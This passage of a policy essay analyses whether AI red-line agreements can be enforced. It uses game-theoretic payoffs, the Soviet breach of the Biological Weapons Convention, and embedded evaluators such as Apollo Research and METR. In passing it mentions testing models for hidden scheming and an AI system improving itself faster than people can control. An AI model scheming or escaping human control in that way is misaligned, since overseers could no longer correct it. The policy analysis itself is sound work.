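All these calculations depend on a reasonable chance of detection. Developers can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders know it exists, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a longer delay makes cheating more tempting. If the chance of detection in the example falls to 10%, the expected penalty is only 0.5 and both developers race again. Embedded evaluators make secrecy harder, but a company could hide its most sensitive project from them, perhaps with its government's help.

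The gain from racing may also be too large for a penalty to offset. If racing alone were worth 50 instead of 5, the expected penalty would have to exceed 46 for holding back to be the best response to a rival that also holds back, and no realistic fine would be large enough. A country that expected superintelligence to make it militarily unbeatable might not fear punishment at all, because no one could impose it. Instead of relying on a penalty afterward, other countries would have to stop the project before it succeeded, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips.

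Critics can add that a weak agreement may be worse than none. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It was public and set the limit at the most obvious point, zero, which is most of what an agreement can offer without penalties. But it had no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union then built an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

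In a pure assurance game, false confidence can help. If both developers overestimate the inspector, both hold back and get the payoff of 4 they wanted. False confidence does harm when one side gains by cheating, as the Soviet leaders apparently thought they did, because the honest side takes fewer precautions. It can also do harm at home, where a government that believes evaluators have the problem under control may stop working on a law. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden scheming, supports embedded evaluations, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions.

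Outside checks can also correct false confidence. Anyone who read only Anthropic's public report in August would have thought the company was clearly below its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) corrected that impression, but only about three months later, a long delay when capabilities change this quickly. Without the evaluators, the public might never have learned how close the company was to the threshold.

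### Where the reply is most convincing

The critics' reply is weakest for red lines on unauthorised copying and on break-ins at other organisations. Developers gain little from either, and outsiders can often detect them. The reply is also fairly weak for red lines on help with biological weapons from publicly sold models. Anyone qualified can test whether such a model refuses dangerous requests, and the company makes little profit from terrorists that could offset a penalty for failing the test.

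Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are much harder cases, because some states would have to enforce the line against themselves. Other countries could impose sanctions, but they would first need proof, and much of the evidence would be in classified systems.

The critics' case is strongest for self-improving AI. A company that automates its own research could gain more than any fine would cost it, the work happens entirely inside the company, and even evaluators with inside access disagree about how far the automation has gone. Developers could agree on something easier to check, such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new frontier models. An embedded evaluator could confirm from the company's records whether the company had waited. But a company could observe every waiting period and still build an AI system that improves itself faster than people can control.
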